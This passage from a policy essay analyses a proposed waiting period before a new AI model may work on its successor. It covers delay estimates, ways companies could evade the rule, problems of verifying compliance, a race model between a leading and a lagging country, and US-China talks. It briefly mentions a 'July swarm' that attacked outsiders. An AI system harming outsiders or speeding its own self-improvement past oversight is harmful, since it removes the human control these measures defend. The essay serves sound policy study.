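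| Day on which the model is finished | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Second | 180 | 187 | 210 | 225 |
| Third | 210 | 224 | 270 | 285 |
| Fourth | 225 | 246 | 300 | 330 |
| Fifth | 233 | 261 | 330 | 360 |

Without a required wait, every later model would arrive before day 240. That can't happen, because chips and experiments take time however clever the researcher is, but the rule is meant to prevent this kind of runaway progress. A 90-day wait delays the fifth model by about four months, and a 14-day wait delays it by four weeks. The gaps between models still shrink in both cases.

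A far more detailed model gives delays of about the same size as the invented numbers do, though the match is partly luck. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days would delay them by two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model.

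Lifland estimates that the six-week delay to pre-training does much less, postponing dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime and the later run benefits from what they find. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect.

Critics want much longer delays than these. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of runaway improvement and the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, and by the formula above the real delay would be even shorter. Lifland thinks many years are needed, and would rather pause AI research now and then negotiate with China.

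Amodei argues only that even a limited delay, in this case 14 days, stops a new model from starting on its successor at once, and he says that Anthropic may extend it. Lifland also sees some value in practising the technique. The rule is defensible on those terms, but it is not a binding limit on the pace of AI development.

### Getting round the wait

Several of the evasions would need no lying.

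A company could improve its models in small steps, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Lifland assumes that it can't, and the estimated delays are shorter without that assumption.

A developer could also use the wait for work it would do anyway. Developers normally test a finished model for safety before relying on it, so if the tests take two weeks, a 14-day wait that starts when training ends adds no delay. People could also dispute when training ended, because a company can train a model further after its first complete version.

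The purpose of research is even harder to establish. Anthropic's rule covers research aimed at improving capabilities, so the new model could look for security flaws or study how models go wrong. Some of that work would also help build a better successor. For example, a tool that finds errors in training code is useful to capabilities researchers as well as the safety team.

A rule that sets a minimum interval between models does not limit how much better each one may be, just as SALT I did not limit how many warheads each launcher could carry. If a company must wait longer between models, it has a reason to put more chips and research into each one. It could also give the old model more computing power during the wait, which would narrow the gap with the new one.

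A regulator could close some of these gaps by counting time from when evaluators receive the model, or by requiring a list of permitted uses, but it would need people inside the company to enforce either rule.

### Can anyone count a rate?

The New Indian Express column objects that SALT capped missiles, which satellites can count, while a rate of self-improvement "cannot be counted from anywhere". It says that a data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. It adds that Amodei's third level needs a way to measure the rate of self-improvement, which nobody has built.

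This objection is correct about satellites, but it weakens the case for a waiting period less than the case for speed limits in general, because a waiting period can be enforced without measuring how fast AI is improving. An inspector would need only the date a company finished a model and the date it first used the model for research. The company's own records would show both, and embedded evaluators could read them.

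But the rule then depends on the quality of the evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a company could write its risk reports to satisfy the law without revealing much. Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, but the New Indian Express column points out that bank examiners work for the supervisor. An AI company invites and contracts its evaluators, and keeps a narrow power to redact what they publish. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, notes that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic.

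Within one country, a government could fix this by licensing evaluators and paying them itself. Between the United States and China, the same check would require each government to let the other's inspectors work among its leading researchers and read their records. Coe and Vaynman found that kind of bargain rare. It would expose far more than counting silos did, because a Soviet satellite over Montana showed only where the missiles were, while an evaluator has to understand the research to tell whether a model is doing capability research.

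### The leader's interest in a slowdown

The state that could least afford new weapons proposed the freeze at The Hague in 1899, whereas the 2026 proposal came from a company near the front of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition pushes companies towards the worst outcomes, but observes that Anthropic is winning that competition. When the September essay appeared, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Karpf objects to letting the industry police its own pace.

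Chinese commentators had raised the point earlier. In June Anthropic published a report on self-improving AI. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) said the report called on the major laboratories to slow down or pause, and noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share sale only days before.

The economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. The New Indian Express column applies this argument to a rule requiring models with a given capability to carry a given certificate, which would freeze the companies' ranking on the day it took effect. The column also gives the main evidence against industry control, which is that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and companies don't usually control a government that is punishing them.

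The wording of a waiting period determines how much it protects the leader. Anthropic's rule applies to models that advance the frontier. If a law used the industry's frontier as its test, companies still catching up would not have to wait, and the rule would hold back only the leaders. That weakens the charge of self-interest but strengthens the next objection.

### Would the laggard sprint?

Amodei wants American companies to slow down and the lead over China to stay as large as possible, through controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and stronger protection against the theft and copying of models. The lead gives democracies time to go slowly. People disagree about how long the lead is. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, calls some Chinese models nearly as powerful as the American ones, while Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks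 China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the lead. Lifland says only that the lead is far shorter than the many years he thinks safety requires.

The New Indian Express column discusses a preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The preprint models a race between a leader and a laggard, who weigh the gap between them, the prize for winning, the harm from losing control and the chance that there is no prize. The race has four possible outcomes, depending on these factors.

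- Both pause, which the preprint calls Safe Harmony.
- Both race, because each fears what the other would do with a win (Preemption).
- Both would rather pause, but neither trusts the other to do it (Trust).
- The leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it (Subversion).

In the column's view, Amodei's essay describes the last of these. The column reports that the laggard in the model stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, not when its supply of chips falls.

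That finding is stronger than it looks at first, and a simple calculation does not bear it out. Say a laggard sprints if

a × V > r × L

where a is the extra chance of winning that it gets by sprinting, V the value of winning, r the extra chance of catastrophe and L the loss it expects from one. With a = 0.3, V = 100, r = 0.05 and L = 300, it compares 30 with 15 and sprints. If it comes to believe that L is 1,000, the right side rises to 50 and it stops. But it also stops if chip controls cut a to 0.1, which makes the left side 10. So controls can work on this arithmetic, provided they really do reduce the laggard's chance of overtaking. They fail if V is high enough, and both governments talk as though it is. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said in Ireland. Scott Bessent, his treasury secretary, said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter.

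Chan's account of Beijing is discouraging for efforts to limit the pace of AI development. Chinese companies also work on self-improving AI, but they believe a takeoff is a long way off because they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly. Policymakers seem to agree. The government worries more about deepfakes of its leaders, chatbots that contradict its position on Taiwan, and social unrest. A government that expects no crisis soon has little reason to slow down, and Chinese companies are trying to speed up.

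Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual one. The naval record supports both claims, since Japan accepted its lower ratio only while it feared what the Americans would otherwise build. An equal waiting period at least avoids a written ratio, but the country that is behind will notice if the waiting period keeps it there.

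### Responses in Washington and Beijing

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the September essay within two days. None of them named a rate, so the endorsements committed them to very little. Within three days, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". He asked when an industry's leaders had ever before sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

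Sacks objected more specifically that the two leading companies needed nobody's permission to slow down, and that legal liability already made them pay for AI that misbehaves. But the July swarm attacked outsiders, who had no contract with OpenAI and could not take their business elsewhere. Liability can compensate them afterwards, but that is little help if the damage is very large.

The White House took up part of Amodei's plan in its voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, according to Amodei, but it did not set a pace for AI development.

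Beijing's public reaction was hostile. Romero quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep American control of the leading technology. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), a mid-September column in the Korea Times, reports a similar warning from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. In July Xi Jinping had said that AI must always stay under human control, while objecting to governments stretching the idea of national security too far.

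Falcucci objects that Amodei called China authoritarian and a grave danger in the same essay in which he invited it to negotiate. The chip controls are a larger problem than this wording, since the plan calls for China to slow down and also aims to keep it behind.

There are signs of some common ground. Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China, found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to the Korea Times column. But only five of the ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the past year.

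### The US–China talks

The US and Chinese governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November their presidents affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* notes. Official talks then lapsed for about two years.

U.S.–China talks on AI revived around Xi's visit to the United States in September 2026. Axios reported on the 25th that the governments had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November and seems to have produced no limit on AI development. Amodei's sequel, at the end of that month, applauded the incident hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation. On 1 December, Lifland still described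 a slowdown deal with China as something to negotiate.

Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, classes the talks as confidence-building rather than arms control. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and exchanges of information, make it less likely that one government will misread an accident as an attack, but they don't limit what either government can build. Schelling and Halperin's broad definition of arms control would include these measures, though the talks do nothing to slow the training of AI models.

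The Korea Times column recommends modest talks for now, in which each side would learn what the other fears and how it is responding. The talks would not seek a package deal and would keep AI separate from the trade dispute. That would rule out Salib's bargain, which depends on linking the two.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, would go further. It recommends that the United States use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for periods of rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways to verify compliance. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The preparation would take time. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not sign their first limits on missile launchers until 1972, after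 the Americans had begun deploying MIRVs.
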